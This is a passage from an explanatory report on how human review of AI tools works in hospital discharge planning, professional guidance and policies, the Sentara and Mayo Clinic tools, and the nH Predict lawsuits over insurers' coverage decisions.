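As software improves from the first row to the second, reviewing every plan becomes much harder to justify as a way of catching errors. An unnecessary permanent move to a care home is probably worse than 50 days in hospital, but a slightly unsuitable package of home visits is not. Judging by the third row, it would be better to review plans while patients are still recovering than to drop review. A conversation on day two adds no delay if the patient can't leave before day five. Removing review also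 wouldn't free every bed, since many patients are waiting for a care worker or a care place rather than for approval.

This sum leaves out the value of reasons, responsibility and a hearing. That value easily justifies ten minutes at the bedside, but not an unlimited wait. It would not justify keeping Mrs Baird in hospital over a weekend just so that a manager who has never met her can approve her discharge.

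### The moral crumple zone

That manager's click may do nothing for Mrs Baird, yet the manager may still be blamed if Mrs Baird comes to harm. Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

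One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, which Airbus had begun replacing on that model but not yet on this aircraft. The automation then handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring systems than steering. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. French investigators named system feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

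The rules also favoured blaming the pilots. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. A clinician is in a similar position if a vendor sells a discharge tool on condition that a professional checks every output. Any error she misses is then treated as hers, however little time she had to find it.

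Elish does not argue that operators are blameless. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off emergency pumps during a partial meltdown in 1979, but they had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored recurrent trouble with a clogged filter. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. The study covers public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

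Harm from a poor discharge often emerges slowly, unlike harm from a plane crash, for example when a temporary placement becomes permanent. This may help professionals, because Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public almost two years after the first one, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Slow harm after a discharge may also leave time for a fair inquiry. But if Mr Baird comes to harm, an inquiry could easily use the log to find the manager who approved thirty plans at once, but not whoever allowed ten minutes for the job or whoever bought a tool with no data on relatives.

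The argument from responsibility holds only if the licensed person really made the decision. If she only confirmed the AI's recommendation, Mrs Baird has someone to blame afterwards, but the confirmation did nothing to protect her.

### Kai's record and the "perfect storm"

The PSA's online workshop on 27 February 2026 addressed the same worry in health and social care, and the report followed in April. Seventeen service users attended, along with sixteen people from regulators, one from a register of practitioners whom the law does not regulate, and four others. Professionals who use AI, the people most likely to be blamed, had separate events and did not attend.

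In one scenario, a social worker with a high caseload uses an AI transcription tool to summarise a conversation with a service user called Kai. The summary wrongly records that Kai was having suicidal thoughts, which Kai never mentioned. The social worker scans the transcript for a couple of minutes and submits the summary as the official record. The error triggers an urgent mental health assessment, which alarms and distresses Kai, although the staff act appropriately on the information they have. Kai could have corrected the mistake in seconds if the social worker had read the summary aloud.

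The group that discussed Kai's case thought existing standards already covered it. Professionals have long dictated notes for someone else to type, and they remain responsible for checking the result. The comparison is only partly fair, because a typist does not normally decide what was important in the conversation. The group also separated responsibility from blame, since the social worker is responsible for the record but may not deserve a sanction because of pressure from the system.

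Other attendees wanted the system, and not only frontline staff, to be ultimately accountable for harm. In the case of Lewis and the unexplained tumour, one group put most of the responsibility on the developer. Almost everyone wanted staff to be able to report mistakes without fear, though some thought a "no-fault" culture might encourage staff to passively accept whatever the AI produced. Attendees agreed that regulators should help to clarify who is responsible, but Smith and colleagues concede that the discussion did not make clear how to determine this. There is also very little relevant case law.

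The report's clearest contribution is its account of when professionals become moral crumple zones. It describes a "perfect storm" of three conditions:

- Their employer or the system requires or encourages them to use AI.
- They don't have enough power to challenge its use or its outputs.
- They keep all the personal responsibility as decision makers.

Kai's social worker meets the last condition because the record is hers. She partly meets the second, because she could have changed the text but her caseload left her little time to discover that it needed changing. It is unclear from the scenario whether her employer pushed her to use the tool.

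An employer could break this combination of conditions by removing any one of them, but which one it removes matters to patients. Sharing the blame more widely would be fairer to the social worker but would leave Kai with the same false record. Giving her the time and authority to challenge the summary could have prevented the mistake. Smith and colleagues suggest that regulators spell out what a professional must do before relying on an AI output, such as confirming that the tool is approved for that use, checking whether the result is plausible and reporting errors. Each duty implies one for the employer. For example, staff can't report errors unless there is somewhere to report them. The group that discussed Kai thought professionals could show such guidance to an employer pressing them to work faster and say "you have to give me time to do the appropriate assurances".

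## How professional guidance and hospital procedures require human review

A case manager can argue more strongly for time to check an AI summary if she can show her employer a written rule. Professional bodies in the United States and Britain have published guidance on AI, and some hospitals and councils now have their own policies. Almost all of these documents call for a person to stay in charge, but far fewer specify which cases a case manager must examine, what she should check, or what happens when she disagrees with the software.

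### What the case managers' association allows

The guidance closest to discharge work comes from the American Case Management Association. In ACMA's *AI in Case Management*, a position statement, the association accepts software that:

- screens patients to decide how much discharge planning each one needs
- ranks the patients on case managers' worklists
- predicts length of stay and readiness for discharge
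- automates referrals and insurance authorisations, and matches patients to providers by insurance network, clinical need and distance
- drafts appeals and chart summaries
- compiles data from the record into assessments.

The safeguards depend on the task. A prediction that a patient is ready to leave guides interdisciplinary rounds, where doctors, nurses, therapists and case managers review the ward's patients together. Several people can therefore object before anyone acts on it. A person must always validate drafts. Screening needs "safety nets" for patients the software wrongly rates as simple. A nurse or doctor can ask for a case manager, signs of social need in the record are flagged, and staff have another chance to notice the patient during rounds.

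An automatic flag would probably have missed Mrs Baird, because the dementia diagnosis is in her husband's record, not hers. But a nurse who heard her worrying about his tablets could have called the social worker, however low Mrs Baird was on the worklist.

ACMA also lists areas that "demand human leadership and cannot be delegated". Clinicians must lead psychosocial assessments and goals-of-care conversations, in which seriously ill patients say what they want from treatment. A pharmacist or clinician must finalise the medicine list and explain it to the patient or family. Software may handle routine reviews of whether care is necessary, but a person must argue for patients whose cases are unusual, for example in a call between the hospital's doctor and the insurer's.

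Software may still compile the record into a "clinician-led" assessment, so Mrs Baird's social worker could open a form that already contains "lives with husband". She leads the assessment in that she can change the entry. ACMA expects clinicians to spend the time saved on contact with patients, but it sets no minimum.

Referral and authorisation automation appears in both lists, in the same words. The other entries in the second list describe what people must do or how they must oversee the software, but this one only names what the software does. It may be an editing slip. A hospital could also take it to mean that software may handle referrals if a person leads the process. That would make sense, because a referral can narrow a patient's choices before anyone has discussed them with her. Suppose software sends Mrs Baird's details to the three nearest nursing homes in her insurer's network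 and one accepts within the hour. Staff will then ask her to agree to a place when they should have asked her to choose one. A hospital that adopts the statement must decide for itself whether a case manager goes through the list with the patient before anything is sent.

### Sign-off, sampling and who may validate

ACMA asks for "clinician sign-off whenever patient safety, education, or care transition needs further scrutiny". Although every discharge is a care transition, this wording does not require sign-off for every patient. A case "needs further scrutiny" only if someone has already noticed a reason for concern, and Mrs Baird's file contains none. A hospital could make the rule firmer by deciding in advance which cases need sign-off. It might require sign-off for every patient over 75 who lives with another older person, whatever the software predicts.

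The statement also calls for sampling audits of AI outputs, especially summaries. An auditor who reads 50 of 1,000 summaries may find that the tool often leaves out who helps the patient at home. That finding can help improve the tool, but the other 950 summaries remain unchecked. ACMA also wants people to validate drafts, so the two checks should work together. Its wording is looser for summaries sent to the next provider, where it asks for "quality sampling and human oversight". A hospital under time pressure could decide that sampling is enough, but the ICO would not accept sampling alone as human involvement in each decision.

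ACMA allows IT staff to support the technical side of validation but not to validate the content. It reserves that for practising case managers who know the subject and preferably hold ACMA's own certification. The association has an obvious interest in recommending its certification, but the division of work is still sensible. An engineer can confirm that a summary matches the notes without noticing that nobody asked who cooks at home.

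Validation continues after launch. Hospitals should retest the software on a schedule, record which experts took part, and write down how staff will respond to errors or "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practice change. ACMA acknowledges that this takes staff time and wants hospitals to budget for it. Its suggested measures of success are length of stay, avoidable days, readmissions and the speed of authorisation. If Mrs Baird went home on day five and her husband came to harm, her discharge would still count as a success on all four measures unless she was readmitted.

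### What hospital accreditors and doctors ask for

Other American guidance deals mainly with how an organisation runs its AI. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, a leading hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, sets out seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The two organisations warn that overreliance on AI could diminish human judgement. But none of the elements requires a person to review each case, so a hospital could adopt them all without anyone examining Mrs Baird's predicted destination.

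The guidance is more useful on the choice of tool. Hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a product and whether they will test it on local patients. The document gives the example of a tool developed mainly with data from younger, healthier people, which may perform worse for older people. That is a serious risk in discharge planning because many difficult cases involve older patients.

Monitoring should depend on how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong, so hospitals should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with documentation. A program that drafts discharge summaries might count as a documentation tool, even though a care agency may know the patient only from that summary. ACMA singles out summaries for auditing, which suits discharge better than sorting tools into these two groups.

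The coalition published detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026, according to CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals the following week. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the programme does not evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate. Certification therefore shows that a hospital has a system for governing AI, but it is not an assessment of the tool that predicted Mrs Baird would go home.

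The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, developed *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) with the Digital Medicine Society, according to Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026). The AMA document lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising and promoting clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, guiding the use of technology, and preparing the next generation of doctors. Clinical judgement includes balancing competing risks and making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

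The AMA does not make this a sign-off rule. It says the aim is not to keep every task physicians now perform, and it wants physicians to help define where human oversight remains essential. That flexibility is reasonable for discharge, where nurses already send patients home under criteria a doctor has agreed. But it leaves each hospital to make the difficult decision about where human oversight is essential.

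The association's House of Delegates adopted stricter policies in the summer of 2026. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the policies oppose "autonomous or semiautonomous AI systems" as substitutes for physician review and call for regulations requiring physicians to lead any use of AI in health care.

That wording, read literally, would put a doctor in charge of the case managers' worklist. ACMA wants professionals who meet its own certification standard to oversee AI in case management. Each association thus gives the oversight role to its own members. A sensible rule would choose the reviewer based on whether the output concerns, for example, Mrs Baird's hip or her home.

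### Social workers ask for clearer rules

The National Association of Social Workers (NASW), the main US professional association for social workers, offers less specific guidance. Its web page *AI and Social Work* collects tip sheets, recordings and articles on ethics, privacy and clinical practice. In August 2026, NASW staff member Galvan (2026) acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence* that clinical social workers have little uniform guidance and told them to take responsibility for their own AI literacy.

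Lloyd (2026) reports in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* that a group revising NASW's Code of Ethics is recommending supplemental guidance on AI. Lloyd also describes new laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah, but they concern AI in mental health care and would not affect a discharge prediction.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,179 American social workers between October 2025 and February 2026. Nearly two-thirds (63.5%) had already used AI in their current role, and the share was almost the same (61.5%) among those in health care and medical social work. They mostly used it to write. About a third used it for correspondence and reports and 29% for clinical documentation, but only 4% used predictive analytics to assess risk.

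They also valued the writing tools more. Of those who rated AI for clinical documentation, 71% found it very or extremely useful, compared with 39% for predictive analytics. Only 49 people rated the predictive tools, so the 39% figure is rough. The difference still fits what social workers do, because a draft saves them typing, while a risk score often covers something they expect to judge for themselves.

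When asked what would help them use AI, 66.8% of respondents chose clear ethical guidelines and 53% chose training. Galvan's advice looks inadequate given that 42% had no role in choosing the AI their workplace adopted. A well-read social worker can recognise that a tool has no information about relatives, but she can't add the missing field or change how many cases she gets in a day.

The survey shows what a large group of social workers want, but they may not be typical. NASW and the federal departments that run services for veterans and the military distributed it, and more than half of the respondents worked in mental health. Participation was voluntary, so those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to take part.

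In a smaller study with similar findings, University at Buffalo researchers surveyed 103 social workers with advanced degrees. The vast majority said their employer provided little guidance and had few policies on AI, according to the university's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026). The university also describes professional bodies, including NASW and the council that sets standards for social work education, as slow to respond. The social workers were describing their workplaces, so better national guidance would help them only if employers acted on it.

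Borah and colleagues try to fill part of the gap by matching recent AI policies to NASW's existing code. On their reading, social workers cannot delegate assessment or clinical judgement, must review and verify AI output, and should ensure clients can request human review. This goes further than ACMA, which insists that humans lead the assessment but does not mention a patient's right to request a review. NASW has not adopted the researchers' interpretation as a rule.

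### Who has to follow what

Most of these documents are not directly binding. ACMA cannot require a hospital to adopt its statement, although a hospital that does may then have to follow it as its own policy. The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate are also voluntary, but it could later add similar requirements to its accreditation standards, which hospitals take very seriously. The AMA's framework states a position for the profession but creates no new duties for individual doctors. NASW's members agree to follow its Code of Ethics, so guidance attached to the code would carry more weight than a tip sheet. The binding American rule is still the federal requirement that a qualified person develop or supervise the discharge evaluation.

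Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a chapter in a London council's procedures manual, notes that there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care. Social workers must still meet the standards of their regulator, Social Work England, and can lose their registration if they seriously breach them. Those standards require them to apply professional judgement and keep accurate records that show how they reached decisions. The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates occupational therapists and physiotherapists, has no AI-specific guidance but applies its general standards on confidentiality and record-keeping. The British Association of Social Workers can advise its members but cannot strike anyone off, because it is not the regulator.

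A social worker who copied a false AI summary into Mrs Baird's record could face a complaint, even though no standard mentions AI. The council that employs the social worker has less reason to allow time for checking, because the regulator's standards for social workers do not apply to it.

### Turning a sentence into a procedure

An employer's own policy can close that gap, since the employer controls workloads and software as well as staff. Sutton Council tells its adult-care staff that AI should not replace professional judgement, that decisions should always involve human oversight, and that they should ask their line manager if in doubt. The principle is clear, but assessors still have to work out for themselves what oversight involves when they have a draft in front of them.

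An NHS trust that runs hospitals in Doncaster and Bassetlaw, in the north of England, requires human review of AI outputs and "substantial involvement from an appropriately qualified human" in decisions in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Underwood and Beech, 2026). Staff need an agreed process for flagging concerns about an output, and the trust must be able to explain the system's logic in plain English. Staff may use free public chatbots only for non-clinical work.

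The rule on review is easy to miss, however, because it appears in a list for people who buy and install AI products. The policy's separate list of employees' duties mentions training, information security and reporting concerns, but not review. The monitoring plan covers the policy's effectiveness and completeness but not whether anyone carries out the reviews. The policy also cites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which Parliament had replaced with Articles 22A to 22D before the trust issued this version in May 2026. The error probably matters little to patients, because the new law remains strict about health data, but staff who look up Article 22 will no longer find it.

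A working procedure needs five things that a general principle leaves out. The last column of this table shows an invented procedure for Mrs Baird's ward.

| Element | NHS trust | Council | A version for the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named approver | A qualified person, not specified by role | Not specified | The case manager assigned to the patient, with a named deputy |
| Mandatory check | A human must review outputs | Human oversight of decisions, no set steps | By noon on day two, talk to the patient and to whoever is expected to help her |
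| Source links | Not required | Not required | Every statement about home links to a dated note or reads "not known" |
| Reason for override | Not required | Records must show how decisions were made | One line of reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing |
| Escalation | An agreed process for flagging concerns | Line manager | A senior clinician settles the disagreement the same day |

The mandatory check would help Mrs Baird most, because it requires someone to talk to her husband early enough not to delay her discharge. The deputy also helps to prevent delay. Without one, if a case manager had a day off, the hospital would have to either discharge late or approve without reading.

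If she has to give a reason whether she agrees or disagrees, agreeing is no longer quicker. The reason for agreeing also has to be specific. "Husband will help at night, confirmed with him" commits her to a fact that a colleague can check, while "reviewed" does not.

The procedure should also specify what the software does if nobody has responded by noon on day two. If the software then adds the predicted destination to the plan automatically, inaction counts as approval. The safer default is to leave the destination blank and alert the deputy. This is slightly less convenient for the hospital, but it keeps an unchecked prediction out of the plan.

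### Sentara's case-manager tool

Sentara Health, which runs 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, has built source links into a tool for case managers. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes how Sentara adapted the tool from a Regard product that its doctors already used. The software searches the patient's present and past records, including some from other health systems. Diagnostic algorithms assess the clinical information, and a language model presents the findings in plain language. A case manager who doubts a statement can click its citation to see the original data.

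Sentara's case managers helped to design the Regard tool. The first version had a single prompt, which gathered the patient's course so far, risk factors and current status for an initial assessment. During the pilot, the case managers asked for a summary of changes in the past 24 hours, and Regard added a second prompt. Sentara says they now use this prompt most, especially on Mondays, when they have to catch up on the weekend before discharge rounds. Their involvement in the design is reason enough to copy Sentara's approach, since most of the social workers in the American survey had no final say over the AI in their workplaces.

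As with other summaries, the citations don't reveal omissions, but the case managers can partly compensate by using the tool to ask their own questions about the chart. Mrs Baird's case manager could ask who helps her at home and what evidence of this the record contains. If the tool found only "lives with husband", the case manager would know what to ask at the bedside.

Sentara gave the hospital version to about 250 case managers in the summer of 2026, and its chief health information officer, Rollin Reeder, says more than 90% use it regularly. The best evidence of an effect comes from a small pilot among case managers who follow patients outside hospital. Between April, before the pilot, and June, their patient encounters rose by 6% and the number of patients they managed rose by nearly 20%. When Sentara withdrew the tool, activity fell back towards its earlier level. This makes it more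 likely that the tool caused the increase, though the figures don't measure how well staff planned care.

Reeder concedes that the effect in hospital is harder to measure. Case managers there can't take on more patients than there are beds, and the whole team got the tool at once, so there is no comparison group. Sentara projects from the pilot that full deployment could save nearly 90,000 hours of work. Patients would benefit most if some of those hours went into conversations, but a health system could also use them to give each case manager more patients.

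Staff have also begun using the tool for appeals of coverage denials and for discharge placement. Each new use needs its own decision about review. A case manager who checks two citations before a routine meeting should probably do more before recommending a nursing home. TechTarget mentions no Sentara rule requiring case managers to open a citation or record a reason.

### Mayo Clinic's palliative-care tool

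Mayo Clinic, a hospital group based in Rochester, Minnesota, uses a software tool to find patients who might benefit from palliative care, which relieves pain and other problems in people with serious illness and helps them decide what they want from treatment. It required a person to check the tool's results before they reached the ward, and tested this arrangement in a randomised trial. These referral decisions raise the same problem as discharge decisions, because a few specialists have to work through a long ranked list of patients.

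*Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) describes software that scored each patient from 0 to 100 and ranked them by predicted need, but could not place any orders. Once each weekday, an operator screened the top-ranked patients, removed any who did not qualify, and emailed 12 names to the palliative care team with the scores and the factors behind them. A team member assessed each patient's need and recorded whether they agreed with the software. If they agreed, the team suggested that the doctors in charge of the patient make a referral.

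Several details made this a real review. The list was limited to 12 patients because that was how many the team could handle. The reviewers were specialists in what the software was predicting, and daily logs recorded their reasons for rejecting a patient. They were not expected to accept every flag, and Wilson and colleagues assumed that only half would be correct when calculating the trial's sample size. Doctors could also refer patients in the usual way, so patients beyond the first 12 had another route to care.

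The trial ran in 12 nursing units from August 2019 to November 2020. All the units began with usual care and switched to the tool in a random order, a stepped-wedge design. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports that patients in the tool group received palliative care consultations at a 44% higher rate than the others, with a plausible range of 11% to 92%. The analysis included only 1,717 of the 2,544 randomised patients, which leaves some doubt about the size of the effect.

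The tool group's odds of returning to hospital were also 25% lower within 60 days and 28% lower within 90 days. The researchers call this evidence exploratory, and there are good reasons for caution. The protocol specified readmissions within 30 days as a measure, but that result is not in the paper's abstract. Units switched to the tool over time, so more of its use fell during the pandemic, which could itself have changed readmissions. The planned analysis adjusts for trends over time, but it is hard to remove the effect of such a large disruption completely.

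Later accounts make the results sound firmer. Becker's Hospital Review reports a 25% reduction in 60-day readmissions, which treats a fall in the odds of readmission as a fall in the number of patients readmitted. If 30% of patients would otherwise have been readmitted, 25% lower odds would reduce that to about 24%, a fall of roughly a fifth. Becker's Hospital Review and Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* also credit the trial with improving patients' quality of life, but the protocol does not list quality of life as an outcome, and the researchers planned to collect no additional data from patients.

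Mayo's trial is good evidence that software and specialists together got palliative care to more patients. It can't show how much the specialists' screening contributed, because it had no third group in which doctors received the software's flags unscreened.

Mayo has since rebuilt the tool with the company Bayesian Health. The new version uses more than 300 variables, including pain scores and medications, according to CAPC's *How Mayo Clinic Adopted an Innovative AI Tool for Palliative Care Utilization*. A member of the palliative care team still monitors the flags, now in real time, and adjusts for staffing and the number of patients in the hospital. That person is therefore rationing the team's care as well as checking the flags. A correctly flagged patient may have to wait because the team has no capacity, and the record should distinguish her from a patient who did not need the referral.

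The software also prepares the referral order in advance and leaves the decision to the physician. Pre-filling a referral is less risky than pre-filling a discharge order, since a mistaken referral usually leads only to an unneeded specialist visit, which the patient can decline. Jacob Strand, who chairs palliative care at Mayo, told Becker's Hospital Review that physicians were sceptical of the recommendations unless the palliative care team had first built a relationship with them. They wanted to know what went into a recommendation and why it would help their patient. Mayo now tracks patients' symptoms along with referral orders, length of stay and readmissions, so it may eventually be able to tell physicians how referrals affect patients.

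## US rules on insurers' decisions to end care, and the nH Predict lawsuits

In the United States, a patient's insurer decides how much nursing or rehabilitation to pay for after a hospital stay, often while the patient is already in the care facility. The hospital may have no say in how long this care lasts, even if it reviewed the discharge plan carefully. UnitedHealth and Humana, two of the largest insurers, face lawsuits alleging that they let a prediction tool called nH Predict make these coverage decisions. No court has yet decided whether they did.

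### When the payments stop

When an insurer decides to stop paying for a patient's stay, it tells her the date coverage will end. She may stay longer if she can pay the bill herself, but otherwise she has to leave, whatever her doctor advises.

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana gives the example of JoAnne Barrows, aged 86, who broke her leg in a fall at home in November 2021. The hospital put the leg in a cast, told her to put no weight on it for six weeks and sent her to a rehabilitation facility. About two weeks later, Humana gave her two days' notice that it would stop paying. Her doctor recommended that she stay because she could not stand on the leg for another four weeks.

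Barrows and her family appealed and lost. They paid for the facility themselves, then moved her to a cheaper assisted living home, where they say poor care made her condition worse. On 22 December she returned home, still with a catheter and unable to get to the toilet without help. If this account is right, the coverage decision served in practice as the discharge decision, and no doctor treating her had judged her ready to go home.

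Her appeals may have failed because the people who heard them repeated Humana's mistake, or because she needed care that Medicare does not cover. Both insurers sold these patients Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide Medicare's benefits under contract with the government. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. Someone who must keep off a broken leg for a month may need a lot of help with washing and moving but little skilled therapy. An insurer could apply the rules correctly and still leave such a patient with nowhere safe to go.

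Suppose Mrs Baird is in a nursing facility after her hip operation and still needs daily therapy. Under Medicare's benefit manual, reviewers should consider whether capable and willing relatives could help her at home. Her husband's dementia is therefore relevant to whether she qualifies, and a reviewer who reads only "lives with husband" could end her coverage by mistake. Once she no longer needs daily skilled care, his dementia will not extend her coverage, even if the couple still need help.

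### What nH Predict produces

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the developer of nH Predict, for $2.5 billion in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates the patient's medical needs, length of stay and target discharge date.

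UnitedHealth Group's description is broader but compatible with this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the estimated length of stay alongside the patient's likely progress, the help she will need at discharge, her risk of returning to hospital, how intensive her therapy should be and where similar patients went. It calls nH Predict a care support tool that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment in good time.

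Those are sensible uses of a forecast. However, if some of the six million left because their insurers stopped paying, its predictions partly reflect how long insurers used to pay. An insurer that ends coverage on the predicted day would then be using its industry's past decisions to justify new ones.

### Who makes the decision, on each side's account

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict determines when payment ends and that employees have little freedom to disagree. They say managers set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. Their complaint cites reporting by the health news site STAT for both claims.

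For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to every patient, it would leave no room for one who recovered slowly. If it applied to the average across an employee's patients, she could let one patient stay longer only by shortening other patients' stays. Either version would be a poor basis for human review because it would penalise staff for using their judgement.

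UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations about targets and discipline. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum as saying that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, "not AI".

The February 2026 memorandum gives UnitedHealth's account of the process. About 1,500 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, review patients already in facilities. They may approve further coverage but not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether a patient still qualifies refers the case to a medical director, a physician who examines the clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria. The company has about 122 medical directors and says they do not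 rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

Coordinators can approve coverage but not refuse it, which is a good safeguard in principle because a refusal needs a second, more qualified person. But UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review each patient. Although coordinators make the final decision on the schedule, the tool could still affect who loses coverage without any physician looking at its output.

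For example, suppose two patients have recovered equally well by day 11, but nH Predict predicted 12 days of care for one and 20 for the other. The first patient's coordinator reviews her on day 11 and refers her to a physician, who finds that she no longer qualifies. The second patient's coordinator plans to review her on day 19, so she keeps her coverage for another week. The physician may have judged the first case correctly without ever seeing the prediction, so both sides' accounts could be partly right.

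UnitedHealth's position has also become more detailed. In the 2025 ruling on its motion to dismiss, the judge wrote that the company denied "any use of nH Predict", while the 2026 memorandum describes several uses. The judge may have shortened a narrower denial. UnitedHealth's lawyers say that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny requests for prior authorisation (approval before care starts), and that coordinators have not used it for prior authorisation since May 2023. Some of the plaintiffs' claims date from 2022, when coordinators could still have used it at that stage.

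### The case against UnitedHealth

The case is named after Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and has since died. His estate and the other plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and want to represent everyone whom UnitedHealth denied benefits because of nH Predict. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the patients had not finished Medicare's appeals process and that federal law overrode their state-law claims.

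Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on both in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs say.

On the first ground, Tunheim agreed that patients must normally go through every level of appeal before they sue. None of the plaintiffs had done so. Patients start with a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews denials, and ask it to reconsider if they lose. They then go to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

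But Tunheim excused them, partly because the process looked futile. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that got close to the final level, so that no case ever finished. He also accepted that waiting could cause harm that later payment would not repair. Patients who can't afford to pay in the meantime go without care, and the plaintiffs say some got worse or died.

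UnitedHealth did better on the second ground, because federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state law on the same subject, except for laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for bad faith and those under Oregon, Minnesota and California law. They would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth made coverage decisions reasonably, a subject Medicare already regulates.

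The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their services, and the plaintiffs say it used AI instead. Tunheim allowed these claims because he could decide them by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what it had written.

The remaining case is narrow but raises an important question. The plaintiffs could win without proving that any patient medically needed more care, but they would have to show that physicians and clinical staff did not really make the decisions. The court may therefore have to define "make". If a physician spent one minute on each case and always agreed with the prediction, the plaintiffs would say that the software decided, while UnitedHealth could point to a physician's name on every denial. An insurer could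 reduce its risk of similar suits by promising less in its plan documents, which would not help patients.

### The order of 9 March 2026

UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to cover only whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny the named plaintiffs' care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the case in this way. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, she required the company to hand over much more:

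- its policies and training on nursing facility claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using the tool
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care
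- records from its internal AI Review Board
- the names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

Elkins also ordered it to produce documents about the savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth. She did not require the source code, the underlying data and rules, or the disciplinary files of every naviHealth employee.

The staff records are probably more useful for this case than the code would have been. The code could have shown how the tool predicted 14 days for a patient, but not what happened to a coordinator who thought the patient needed 20. If the alleged 1% target existed, it should appear in performance reviews or training materials. The sample of 300 patients could also show how often coverage ended on or near the predicted day, if the plaintiffs can match the names to the patients' files.

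Elkins cited an October 2024 Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This supports the plaintiffs' suspicions but doesn't isolate the software's effect, because UnitedHealth also got new reviewers and procedures when naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019. Elkins therefore wanted the older documents, which allow a comparison of the company's practices before and after the change. She did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that question for later in the case.

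UnitedHealth first had 21 days to comply. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the court gave it another 30 days because of the volume of records. In May, Elkins dealt with a request for another short extension.

The plaintiffs say that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the human decisions they had been promised. In August the two sides argued over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). If it succeeds, the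 plaintiffs could recover little even if they prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise.

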